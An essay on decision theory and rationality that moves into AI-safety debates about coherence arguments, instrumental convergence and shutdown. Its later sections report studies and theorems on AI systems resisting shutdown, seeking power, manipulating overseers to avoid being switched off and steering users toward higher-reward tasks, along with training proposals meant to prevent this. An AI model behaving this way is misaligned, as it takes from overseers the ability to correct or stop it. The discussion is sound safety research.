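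In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argues that having beliefs and desires consists in being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way. He rejects the cruder view that anything predictable is an agent. He imagines someone who says that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that it would. Attributing beliefs and desires to the vending machine adds nothing either, because we can learn everything we want to know about it from the design stance.

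Dennett treats the thermostat as a borderline case. Someone could connect the same simple device to a float and use it to control the water level in a tank, so its states have no special connection with temperature. Dennett then imagines giving it more abilities, such as checking whether the people in the room are shivering, learning which corners are cold and ordering its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to connect the device to anything else without redesigning it, and more useful to describe it as having beliefs about the room. He sees no point in this series at which real belief begins.

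He also argues that the patterns are real. In his example, Martians know enough physics to predict the movement of every particle on Earth without ever thinking of people as having beliefs. They could predict each finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order. But they would miss that the broker could have placed the same order by telephone or letter, with quite different movements and the same effect on the market.

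Critics reply that the right behaviour might have the wrong kind of cause. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation just by looking up each reply in a vast table, which its programmers filled in beforehand. Dennett answered that no such table could exist, because covering every series of just 100 yes-or-no observations would take more than 10³⁰ entries. This is a good reason to infer intelligence from sensible behaviour across many circumstances, since a real system must produce that behaviour in some other way. But Block was objecting to the claim that intelligence is nothing more than such behaviour, and his objection only requires the machine to be conceivable.

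Even if Dennett is right about agency, his theory doesn't define rationality as a kind of regularity. To use the intentional stance, a predictor must already have some idea of what it would be rational for the agent to believe and do. For example, the choices of the woman who always picks the coldest room, taken alone, fit a preference for cold. But someone taking the intentional stance would also have to account for her shivering and complaints, and would find it difficult to see her as rational.

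### Ross on insects

The philosopher and economist Don Ross accepts the conclusion the critics find absurd. In *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science* (2005), he argues that insects fit the economic model of an agent well, and better than people do. An insect's preferences stay much the same throughout its life, so a single utility function can describe its behaviour. People's preferences change as they grow up, join groups and respond to what others expect of them. Ross therefore thinks a whole human life is more like the history of a country than the history of a single economic agent.

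On this view, it is no objection that the model applies to creatures that don't reason, because it was never a theory of reasoning. Many economists disagree. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, notes that mainstream economics counts an explanation as "economic" to the extent that it appeals to individuals' rational choices. Ross keeps the mathematics but drops the suggestion that it describes good reasoning.

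That is a reasonable defence of economics, but accepting it means accepting much of what the critics say about rationality. If insects are the model's best examples, fitting it can't be what people admire in someone who thinks well. It would also be unclear why a person should correct her preferences to fit it. Gustafsson's money pumps are meant to show that preferences which violate the axioms are irrational, but it makes little sense to criticise a wasp for being irrational.

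### The axioms as necessary conditions

A decision theorist can accept that the heating controller isn't rational and still defend the axioms, by treating them as necessary but not sufficient for rationality. Similarly, someone who contradicts herself has made a mistake, but avoiding contradiction doesn't make her a good thinker. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* presents its model as normative and says that economists can use it to explain behaviour if they add the hypothesis that people are largely rational. That hypothesis needs its own evidence, and it would be plainly false of a vending machine.

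This reply rejects the premise that an agent is rational whenever its choices fit the pattern, which some theorists accept. *Rational choice* proposes a definition that applies to choice behaviour alone. On this definition, a person's choice behaviour is rational if and only if no series of choices that it permits leads to an outcome she would not have chosen directly from all the outcomes the series could have had. The job candidate fails this test because he would never choose contract A less three dollars if he could have A for nothing. The test is more lenient than the usual axioms in some respects. For example, it doesn't require contraction consistency, which Sen's dinner guest violated by refusing the last apple.

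The heating controller passes the test if its schedules always lead to the temperatures it would have picked directly. According to the paper, the definition implies that one could talk any irrational person out of her preferences, which helps explain why failing the test is a fault in a person. But this explanation assumes someone who can follow an argument and change her mind. A badly designed controller can't do that, and the definition doesn't require it.

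Some critics also deny that the axioms are necessary. Outlook India's *Some Choice Adjectives*, a review of Sen's work, reports his view that a person can be "consistently moronic" and that consistency isn't necessary for rationality. Osmani attributes to Sen the stronger complaint that some consistency conditions stop people from using their reason, because they require the dinner guest to ignore how many apples are left. Sen also rejects completeness. In the story of Buridan's ass, the animal starves between two haystacks because it can't find a reason to prefer either. The New York Review of Books points out that an ass that always ate from the left would have survived, so an unthinking habit can serve an animal better than a search for the best option. Sen's remedy is to take either haystack without ranking them, since neither is worse than the other and both are better than starving.

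The outcome of these disputes over which axioms a rational agent must obey doesn't affect the careful version of the objection. Even if all four axioms were necessary, the woman who always picks the coldest room and the heating controller would satisfy them, and that wouldn't make either of them rational. The careful version therefore still holds against anyone who thinks a coherent pattern of choice is sufficient for rationality. It doesn't apply to Ross, who makes no such claim, or to decision theorists who use the axioms only to identify mistakes. The crude version fails because one highly predictable agent already counts as irrational under the money-pump argument, and because good players of matching pennies try not to be predictable.

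The critics still need to say what a rational agent has that the controller lacks. "A capacity to deliberate" is too vague, since a circuit with a threshold deliberates in a sense. Sen answers that rational people subject their aims as well as their actions to reasoned scrutiny.

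## Accounts of rationality that do not rest on maximisation

If rational people question their own aims, as Sen thinks, they need some standard for judging them.

### Consistency among beliefs, aims and acts

Piper (2013), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, takes from Kant the standard that a rational agent keeps its beliefs, aims and actions logically consistent with one another. She divides this into two requirements. Horizontal consistency means that the concepts a person uses to make sense of things don't contradict themselves or each other. Vertical consistency means that the person accepts what those concepts imply. For example, someone who sees a pencil as three-dimensional, and takes three-dimensional things to have length, must see the pencil as having length.

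Piper applies the same logic to preferences. Since the standard notation doesn't show that a cycle is a contradiction, she writes a preference for A over C as a preference for "A and not C". The job candidate's cycle then commits him to both "A and not C" and "C and not A", which contradict each other. He has to stay consistent from one comparison to the next, and the cycle is a fault even if nobody offers him a trade.

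The account also differs from expected utility theory in how it treats ends. In *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, Piper (1988) objects that the maximising model gives no criteria for judging an agent's final ends. The recluse Howard Hughes spent his last years drugged in a dark, sealed room, watching old films and accumulating land and money. If those were his final ends and he pursued them efficiently, he counts as rational under the model.

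Suppose a woman wants to spend her evenings howling at the moon, and her preferences obey all four axioms. Piper argues that she still has a reason not to howl, whatever she desires, because she thinks of herself as a human being and regular howling doesn't fit her idea of how human beings behave. She could try to ignore the habit, explain it away or disown it, but eventually she would have to stop thinking of herself as human or stop thinking of the howling as her own action. Piper intends this as a weak test that excludes very strange ends but not selfish or immoral ones.

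The result depends on what the woman already believes about human beings. If she had grown up in a village where everyone howled at the moon, her howling would not conflict with those beliefs. Piper's test can expose conflicts between an end and the rest of a person's outlook, but it can't show that the outlook is sensible. Piper also concedes that her arguments presuppose the value of rationality and will do little to persuade anyone who denies it. *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin 2001) defends the opposing view that a person's reasons depend on her desires and values. Hubin thinks that critics who find this view too undemanding are relying on intuitions that its supporters don't share and don't need to.

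### Choosing what is good

Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* keeps maximisation but replaces utility with goodness. On his definition, a rational choice maximises expected goodness, which is the probability-weighted average of how good an option might be. The woman who always picks the coldest room satisfies the four axioms. But if she believes that the warm room is better, she is irrational on Wedgwood's account, because she keeps choosing what she has reason to think is worse.

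Believing that one option is probably better isn't enough to justify choosing it. Suppose someone is 60% confident that job A is better than job B by one unit of goodness, and 40% confident that B is better by ten. The expected advantage of A is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4,

so she should take B.

Wedgwood's main example against utility is a woman choosing between a career in the army and one in the church. Neither is better, and they aren't equally good, so she may choose either. If she is also offered a second army career that is the same except that it pays $500 more, she may choose that one or the church, but not the original army career. The church now ranks above the original army career, although it didn't when they were the only two options. Wedgwood concludes that an option's value can depend on what else is available, while a utility function gives each option one fixed value.

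A defender of utility could treat "the army when a better-paid army career is available" as a separate option. Wedgwood replies that this would make it impossible for the same outcome to occur in many different lotteries, as the representation theorems assume. But the defender can instead use a set of utility functions, as for the egg and the album, and let the woman choose any option that at least one function ranks highest. Every function ranks the better-paid army career above the original, so she may never choose the original when both are available. This gives the right answer in both situations without changing any option's value. The case counts against inferring preferences directly from choices, but not against utility functions in general.

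Wedgwood also has to explain what kind of goodness he means. It seems reasonable to prefer 100 units of some ordinary good to an even chance of 0 or 201 units, even though the gamble averages 100.5. Wedgwood therefore introduces a special kind of goodness, "choiceworthiness", designed to fit the theory. His definition would be circular if the only way to find out how choiceworthy an option is were to ask what a rational person would choose. He leaves a full account of choiceworthiness for later work.

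### Actions that take time

Piper and Wedgwood both assess preferences or choices. Tenenbaum (2023), summarising his book *Rational Powers in Action*, starts instead from intentional actions, most of which take time. On his account, agents are rational when they pursue sufficient means to their ends, as when a baker mixes batter to make a cake. *Rational Powers in Action III*, one of his blog posts on the book, points out that such actions have gaps. The baker can answer the phone while the cake is in the oven, which is neither a means to making the cake nor a failure to pursue that end.

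Another post, *Rational Powers in Action II*, describes a man who daydreams on the subway all the way to work. He could have marked a student's paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat. If he would have preferred any of these options, he fell short of the decision theorist's ideal. A decision theorist might excuse him because nobody can weigh every option all the time. Tenenbaum thinks the man needs no excuse, because he was travelling to work and did so perfectly well.

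Tenenbaum also argues that we can't judge how rational someone was over a period just by checking each moment in it. Suppose a woman wants to write a book within ten years. Every day, there is something else she would rather do, and one day off won't stop her finishing. If she takes every day off for that reason, she never writes the book. It is hard to find a day on which she made a mistake, but she clearly pursued her aim badly over the ten years.

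Her aim doesn't specify exactly how many days she should write. Similarly, someone who wants to read novels and do his job well may have no view on whether 3,182 novels and barely adequate work are better than 3,181 novels and slightly better work. Tenenbaum thinks a theory of rationality shouldn't require such a view. But it should assess how people carry out their choices. If Mary prefers an apple to a pear, choosing the apple may be rational, but climbing an electric fence to get it is not if she can predict that the shock will destroy her sense of taste.

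*Rational Powers and Inaction*, a discussion of the book, questions its focus on agents who know of a sufficient means to their end. A hiker trying to reach a hut before dark, for example, may have to choose between a short path that could be flooded and a long one that could take too long. Expected utility theory applies directly to this choice, but a principle about sufficient means needs a further rule when no means is certain to work.

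### Limited time and computation

The economist Herbert Simon objected to maximisation because real agents have limited information, time and computing power, an idea known as bounded rationality. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, proposing that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and can do. The standard therefore applies to how the agent chooses. One procedure Simon proposed is satisficing, in which the agent decides what would be good enough and takes the first option that meets that threshold.

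Suppose someone looking for a flat rates each one from 0 to 100 and takes the first that she rates 70 or more. She might have found a better one if she had kept looking, but looking takes time, and her rule may be a sensible way to use it. Choosing the first option that is good enough is called satisficing. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) relates it to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's view that such rules of thumb are adaptations to an environment and not errors.

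Resource-rational analysis, a more recent approach in cognitive science, brings back maximisation. As *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains, it includes the cost of thinking in the utility function, and the agent picks the decision rule with the best balance of results and costs. The same method works for the time spent viewing flats. If the best flat so far has a rating of r, one more viewing will improve on it by an average of

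(100 − r)² / 200.

If each viewing is as bad for her as losing two points from the flat's rating, she should keep looking until the average gain from another viewing falls to two points, which happens when the best flat so far is rated 80. Her best rule is therefore to take the first flat rated 80 or more, so satisficing maximises utility if she sets the right standard.

To calculate the figure of 80, she has to know how good the available flats tend to be. The calculation also takes effort, and if she has to take that effort into account, she must first work out whether the calculation is worth doing, which also takes effort, and so on without end. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) reports a distinction between models that add such effort to ordinary optimisation and models of genuinely bounded rationality. Simon's satisficer avoids the endless calculation by not trying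 to prove that her standard is the best. But we then need some other reason to call a standard of 70 sensible and a standard of 5 careless.

Bounded rationality is a better guide than ideal maximisation for people with little time, but it doesn't add the ability to question one's goals, which the critics found missing. The heating controller, for example, needs very little computation but can't question its target.

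### Acting to make predictions come true

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, describes another model for agents with limited computing power. It comes from theoretical neuroscience and treats an agent as an active predictor. Instead of a utility function, the agent has a goal distribution g, which assigns high probabilities to the observations it wants. An observation x is surprising to the extent that g gives it a low probability, and −log g(x) measures the surprise. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest score on

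F = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ),

where xₜ is what it observes at time t and zₜ is the state of the world, which it can't see directly. The first sum is the surprise it expects. The second is the information it expects its observations to give it about the world.

Levine describes a creature whose goal distribution, g, is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold surprises it, so it puts on a coat. Suppose g gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1, so that warmth has a surprise of about 0.11 and cold about 2.30. If the creature has a 95% chance of staying warm with a coat and a 40% chance without one, its expected surprise is about 0.22 with the coat and 1.42 without it. If we ignore the information term, the creature wears the coat.

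The agent in this model predicts its own observations and acts to make the predictions come true. This is different from the predictability that critics say decision theorists confuse with rationality, which is how well an observer can predict the agent. A vending machine, for example, is predictable in the critics' sense even though it makes no predictions itself.

An active predictor can have a reason to be unpredictable. Suppose it can enter either of two rooms, its goal distribution favours neither, and it can tell which room it is in once it arrives. It learns nothing by arriving if it decided on a room in advance, but if it chose at random, it learns which room it is in, and its score improves by log 2, or about 0.69. Choosing at random also makes it harder for anyone else to predict.

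Critics of the model object that an agent trying to avoid surprise would sit in a dark, quiet room. As Levine explains, this would follow if the agent measured surprise against what it expected to observe. Defenders usually reply that the agent measures surprise against its goal distribution, and that it also values information. But the model gives the agent no way to judge its goal distribution, so the agent has the same limitation as the heating controller.

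### Restating the accounts with a richer utility function

Defenders of expected utility can reply that the theory covers most of these cases once the utility function includes enough of what matters. Restating an account this way keeps its content only if we can work out the new utilities without first looking at the choices or verdicts they are supposed to reproduce. Otherwise the restatement is open to the emptiness objection.

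In the search for a flat, we can predict what the woman will do if we measure separately how many points she loses with each viewing. When the loss rises from two points to eight, for instance, her best standard falls from 80 to 60. But if we infer the loss from the standard she uses, we can make any standard look optimal. A standard of 20 would be right if she lost 32 points with each viewing.

Most of the active predictor's score translates easily into expected utility. Levine shows that minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility when utility is the sum of log g(xₜ). The information term is harder to translate. The agent with two rooms would rather choose at random than go to either one. No utility function that depends only on which room it enters can produce this preference, because the expected utility of choosing at random is an average of the two rooms'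 utilities. The outcome would also have to include how uncertain the agent was beforehand. Including this uncertainty makes a substantive claim if we have other evidence that the agent values learning.

Utility maximisation can reproduce Wedgwood's recommendations if the utility of each option is set equal to its choiceworthiness. But this gives up the claim that rational people maximise the satisfaction of whatever they happen to prefer. Wedgwood points out that preferences then play no part in determining the choice, because beliefs about what is good already settle it.

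The maximiser can explain why a woman who wants to write a book should not take every day off by assigning utilities to whole decades. But a single utility function implies an exact exchange rate between progress on the book and other pleasures, which she may not have. A set of utility functions would allow for some of this vagueness. According to *Rational Powers in Action II*, such revisions still make the mistake of starting from preferences instead of the pursuit of ends.

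Piper's judgement of the woman who howls at the moon is the hardest to restate in terms of utility. Giving howling a very low utility would describe someone who doesn't want to howl, but this woman does. The maximiser could suggest that she has a stronger desire to go on seeing herself as an ordinary human being, and her other choices might provide evidence for this. If the suggestion is false, the maximiser has no ground left for criticising her, while Piper would still say that she has a reason to stop.

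## From coherent preferences to the goals of advanced AI

Expected utility theory doesn't tell anyone what to want, but some writers have used it to predict what advanced AI systems will want. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of their argument in 2007 and 2008, and Yudkowsky defended another in later essays. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms can lose things it values and get nothing in return.
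2. A capable agent will avoid such losses, if necessary by correcting its preferences.
3. It will therefore act as an expected-utility maximiser.
4. An expected-utility maximiser pursues goals.
5. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so the agent will try to gain resources and will resist anyone who tries to change it or switch it off.

The first three steps make up the coherence argument. The last two make it a reason to worry, since a capable agent whose goals differed from people's would be hard to stop.

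Omohundro defined an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to achieve them, so he didn't derive its goals from coherence. He then argued that it would want to turn those goals into a utility function and protect that function from change. Shah objects to a more ambitious argument, that intelligence and the coherence theorems are enough to show that a system has goals. Some defenders deny that Yudkowsky ever meant this, but Shah used to hear the argument often.

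### Whether capable agents become coherent

Thornley's rule for the egg and the album lets an agent avoid sure losses without having complete preferences. Even an agent that does lose money may not change its preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions under which the threat of loss would lead it to change them. The agent has to notice the inconsistency, which may be hard if the problem lies in how its many preferences fit together. The likely loss has to be large enough to be worth dealing with. The agent also has to be able to change its preferences and to take the loss as a reason to do so. The job candidate might instead conclude that three good trades can't add up to a bad deal.

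A common reply is that people shouldn't expect to catch a superintelligent agent in an inconsistency, because if they could see it, so could the agent. Shah accepts this and adds that an agent might leave a flaw alone if fixing it wasn't worth the trouble, but that people wouldn't find a way to exploit such a flaw either. Levine suggests that competition may favour coherent agents over time, even if nobody designs them that way, because agents with exploitable inconsistencies end up poorer.

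Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that maximising expected utility is often too hard to compute. Suppose an AI system packs relief boxes from 40 kinds of item, and the value of each item depends on what else is in the box. There are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible boxes, and every new kind of item doubles the number. The system could search for a good box without checking them all, but its choices might then be inconsistent. It could instead give each item a fixed score and add up the scores. Its choices would then be coherent, but they would ignore the fact that tins are of little use without a tin opener. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that, for many kinds of utility function, an agent must choose between approximating what it values and obeying the axioms, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

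This is a strong objection to the claim that capable agents will maximise utility exactly, but it does less to show that they won't have goals. A chess program, for example, plays to win even though it too can't work out the best move in most positions.

### Whether maximising utility requires goals

Shah disputes the step from maximising utility to pursuing goals. Like his twitching robot, an agent that always picks the option labelled "A" maximises some utility function without pursuing a goal.

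He also considers a world without chance, where an AI system can predict the result of everything it does. Lotteries do not matter there, so the axioms require little more than transitive preferences. He argues that if advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous in that one too, but that hardly anyone would infer from transitive preferences alone that a system will take over the world.

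Shah sees the theorem as a way to describe an agent's choices compactly. With 1,000 outcomes, recording the agent's choice from every pair would take 499,500 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 1,000 outcomes contains the same information. Once the agent also chooses among lotteries, there are infinitely many pairs, but 1,000 utilities are still enough if it obeys the axioms. The theorem allows any utilities, so we can't infer from it which outcomes an AI system would rank highest.

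Shah argues that even a highly intelligent system could just twitch, because it could contain an excellent model of the world that had no effect on its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about the people who build AI systems. He thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, and denies only that the theorems prove they will.

### A summary of behaviour as a prediction

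The objection about predictability applies to this argument too. Critics of the maximising model complained that a regular pattern of choice doesn't make a mechanism rational. It also doesn't give the mechanism a goal that would explain what it does next. If a utility function only summarises a system's behaviour, it can't cause that behaviour or explain what the system will do in new circumstances. But the argument's conclusion is about new circumstances, such as the first time a system can stop people from switching it off.

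Levine describes a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address. An observer who saw only the deliveries could suppose instead that the drone had an accurate map and wanted pizzas on the highway. Both accounts fit everything the drone has done, but if an engineer installs a correct map, a drone that wants to reach the customer will fly to the door, while one that wants to reach the highway will keep landing there. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, an observer can't infer both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone.

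A behaviourist such as Thoma can reply that preferences include the choices a system would make in other circumstances, for example if it had a new map. A utility function that covered all those choices would predict where the drone will land. But nobody could write it down without already knowing where the drone would land, or having some other reason to expect its old pattern to continue. That reason would have to come from how the drone works or how it was built.

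### Grace on internal conflict

Grace (2021) tries to supply such a reason in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She agrees with Shah that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but replies that it can still make some behaviour more likely, and that an agent may be internally incoherent even when an observer can make sense of everything it does.

In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer could say that the program likes agreeing to things. But if it has some mechanisms that favour better memberships and others that favour saving money, and it weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its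 own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave the same way, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

She also expects agents that become more coherent to become more goal-directed. Suppose an agent is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen. It will more likely settle on about twelve than come to want some exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and get more of what it already wanted, just as a company achieves more if it doesn't keep replacing its chief executive with someone who reverses every policy. But Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure to become coherent is. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of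 years of evolution, and a system with no preferences may not be under this pressure at all.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that nobody has explained what it means for a physical system to be a coherent maximiser. Every system qualifies if the definition depends only on behaviour, and a definition that depends on something inside the system has to specify what that is. Grace suggests that an inner mechanism might count as a preference if it tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but Ngo points out that this again describes behaviour.

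Ngo compares utility to the health points in a video game. A character who runs out of points dies, and one could prove theorems about why it is good to have more. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Another commenter replied that such points, if doctors could assign them, would be very useful for deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said they would be a poor guide for anyone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and tissues. He thinks people who reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities make the same mistake as someone who designs a liver in terms of health points.

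Grace's parked cars show that inner conflict can matter before anyone has a theory of it. But we know what an argument between two people is, and we can ask them about it. No one yet has a general way to recognise the corresponding conflict in an AI system, so it is hard to say which systems are under the pressure she describes.

Although their titles suggest more disagreement, Grace and Shah both accept that an agent with some weak goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. Shah objected to an earlier step, the inference from being intelligent to having any goals at all.

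### Kosoy on agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, thinks the theorems were never meant to establish that earlier step. Kosoy reads Yudkowsky as claiming that if an agent is goal-directed, expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. Such agents deserve study because they are the main source of danger, and because systems that can plan far ahead may be the best protection against other dangerous systems. Kosoy concedes that the model implies almost nothing until someone restricts the utility function, and wants theorems with better assumptions.

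On this reading, Shah's twitching robot is no counterexample, because it has no goals. The reading also means that the theorems give no reason to expect advanced AI to have goals. Kosoy argues instead from what general intelligence requires. Shah had offered Google Maps as a system that plans well without trying to gain power. Kosoy replied that it plans only within a map people have given it, whereas any planner able to build its own sophisticated model of the world would find resources useful for carrying out its plans. Having a person carry out the plans wouldn't help much, since someone who blindly follows a plan she can't understand is in effect an extension of the system.

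Shah still thinks a system could find plans leading to results people want without pursuing resources for itself. This disagreement is about how planning systems work, and the axioms don't help to resolve it.

### Goals from training

Another reply to Shah is that training supplies the goals. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's actions and adjust the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. A system that kept paying to trade in circles, like the job candidate, would score badly in almost any environment where scores depended on later results. Training would therefore remove a preference for trading in circles, even though some utility function over whole histories ranks that behaviour highest.

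One commenter, who expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, accepted this as a good argument but pointed out that it adds the premise Shah said was missing. The system cares about outcomes because people trained it on outcomes. That training is a much stronger reason to expect goals than the theorems are, at least for systems trained this way.

It remains unclear which goal the system will have. Levine warns that an agent trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, especially in an environment unlike the one it trained in. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár model the possible consequences by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Suppose a robot reaches an unfamiliar building, where it can either shut down for good or go to any of nine rooms and stay there.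 None of these ten final states appeared in its training, so training doesn't affect their rewards. If all the ways of distributing rewards among them are equally likely and the robot cares enough about the distant future, shutting down is the best option only about one time in ten.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that these reward functions are equally likely. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it. Current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a system that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Such a system could likewise learn from other cases that it should obey a request to shut down.

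Thorstad's criticism of the assumption is convincing, although it doesn't guarantee that a system will generalise as its developers hope. All the reward functions in Krakovna and Kramár's model fit the robot's past behaviour equally well. To choose between them, we have to know something about what the robot learned, and we can't get that from a utility function fitted to that behaviour.

### From goals to power

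The last step of the argument is that most goals give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid interference. Thorstad accepts that staying switched on would help with many goals, but an agent may have several goals at once. Suppose a robot wants to deliver parcels and to respect its owner's wishes. Resisting shutdown would help it deliver parcels but conflict with its owner's wishes, so we can't predict what the robot will do unless we know how much each goal matters to it.

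Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what will happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI system that cared about human wishes might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asked it to stop. The request would also be evidence that continuing was dangerous. The theorem doesn't rule out such systems, though Thornley is concerned with agents whose training has failed to make them care enough about those wishes.

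*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a simple environment devised by Alexander Turner and colleagues. An agent can enter the left room, enter the right room, or shut down permanently. Only the rooms offer further choices, so agents tend to avoid shutdown to keep their options open. The paper argues that this would lead to catastrophe if agents thought they had to completely disempower humanity to prevent shutdown. The environment itself gives no reason to think that they would.

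Power may also be a poor basis for prediction. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

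### Training agents to have incomplete preferences

If capable agents don't have to obey every axiom, developers may be able to choose which ones an AI system obeys. Recent proposals concentrate on completeness. If an agent with complete preferences didn't care whether it shut down today or tomorrow, a slight improvement to the option of shutting down tomorrow would make it prefer that option, just as an extra dollar breaks a tie between two pots of money, and it might then resist being shut down today. An agent with a preferential gap between the two options would still have no preference after the slight improvement, so it wouldn't resist for that reason.

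*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. An agent might prefer earning its user $200 in a one-day run to earning $100 in a one-day run, but have no preference between either of these and earning $1 million in a one-week run. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. He shows that, with some further conditions, such an agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down. It therefore won't give up anything to delay shutdown, even if its other preferences are bad.

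Ordinary training tends to produce complete preferences in this behavioural sense. In the environments that developers often use, there is always an optimal policy that never chooses at random, so a fully trained agent may simply make the same choice every time. Thornley's method is to reward an agent less for repeating a length of life, while preventing it from remembering the lengths it chose before. For a coin of value c, the agent receives

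λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where i is the number of the current run, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a life of this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent collects everything it can. On its second run, it gets about 0.95 for repeating the first length and 1.05 for switching. It can't remember which length it chose, so it does best by choosing at random.

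Thornley et al. first tried this method on simple agents that moved around a grid (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*). Cullen, Garland and colleagues later tested whether it worked on new grids and on a language model (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026). The agents collected coins and could press a button that gave them more time. With ordinary rewards, they chose the same lifespan almost every time. With Thornley's rewards, they chose their lifespan much more randomly and also collected 74% of the coin value available in the time they chose, against 64% to 67% for the ordinary agents. In 1,000 written versions of the task, a small Llama model trained this way pressed the button 436 times and always took the best coin it could reach in the time available. The ordinary model pressed the button every time.

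Cullen and colleagues also gave the language models a chance to influence a human overseer and so avoid shutdown. The ordinary models did so in 91% of cases and the specially trained ones in 47%. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* later reported results for models that could give something up to influence when they shut down. Training reduced the average probability that they would do so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. These are large reductions, but an agent that fully met Thornley's conditions would never do so. The models' pattern of choosing at random between short and long lives in a coin game carried over only partly to a different situation.

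An agent might also complete its preferences to protect itself from money pumps. Thornley replies that it could stick to a plan instead, and that it doesn't matter whether Gustafsson is right to call this irrational, as long as developers can train an agent to do it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems that support Thornley's position against John Wentworth and David Lorell's claim that agents with incomplete preferences pursue dominated strategies.

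Thorstad objects that choosing at random makes an agent less effective. Suppose an agent gets a coin worth 2 if it doesn't press the button and a coin worth 4 if it does. An agent that presses half the time averages 3, while one that always presses gets 4. If the second coin is worth 100 instead, the averages are 51 and 100. Cullen and colleagues score both agents as fully useful, because they measure only how well an agent uses the time it has chosen, and they acknowledge that this isn't what people ordinarily mean by "useful". Thorstad thinks developers should find out how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept this loss.

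Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend Thornley's idea from shutdown to changes of task. Suppose an assistant's utility is the sum of its rewards on every task, and it gets 10 for summarising a memo and 3 for fixing a bug. It has a reason to persuade its user to ask for summaries. They suggest giving the assistant complete preferences about how to do each series of tasks, but none between one series and another. It would still try to fix the bug well, without caring whether the user asked for something else. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

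People's preferences may be incomplete too. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and those people have to pick one even if they can't rank them. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that someone who can't rank the answers may choose differently when she sees the same pair again. A system that assumes her preferences are complete will treat this as a mistake. In their model, an assistant always defers to a fully rational person, but may not defer to one who makes mistakes unless it accounts for its own uncertainty about what she wants. Treating a preferential gap as an error could therefore make the assistant less willing to let her overrule it.

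Benavoli and colleagues would also give up continuity. If obeying an instruction to shut down has a utility of 100, a task worth 101 outweighs it. They propose that a system first compare its options by whether they obey the instruction, and consider the task only to break ties. No task could then be valuable enough to justify disobeying. But such a system would abandon any amount of useful work to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of disobeying, like the woman who pays a fee to avoid the tiniest risk of death.

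## Measuring goals and coherence by the predictability of behaviour

Ngo complained that nobody had explained what it means for a physical system to be a coherent maximiser. Researchers have since proposed two metrics, both calculated from behaviour, that bear on this question. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how well a goal predicts an agent's actions. Error-incoherence measures how much of an AI model's error comes from variation between repeated attempts.

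### Scoring a goal by its predictions

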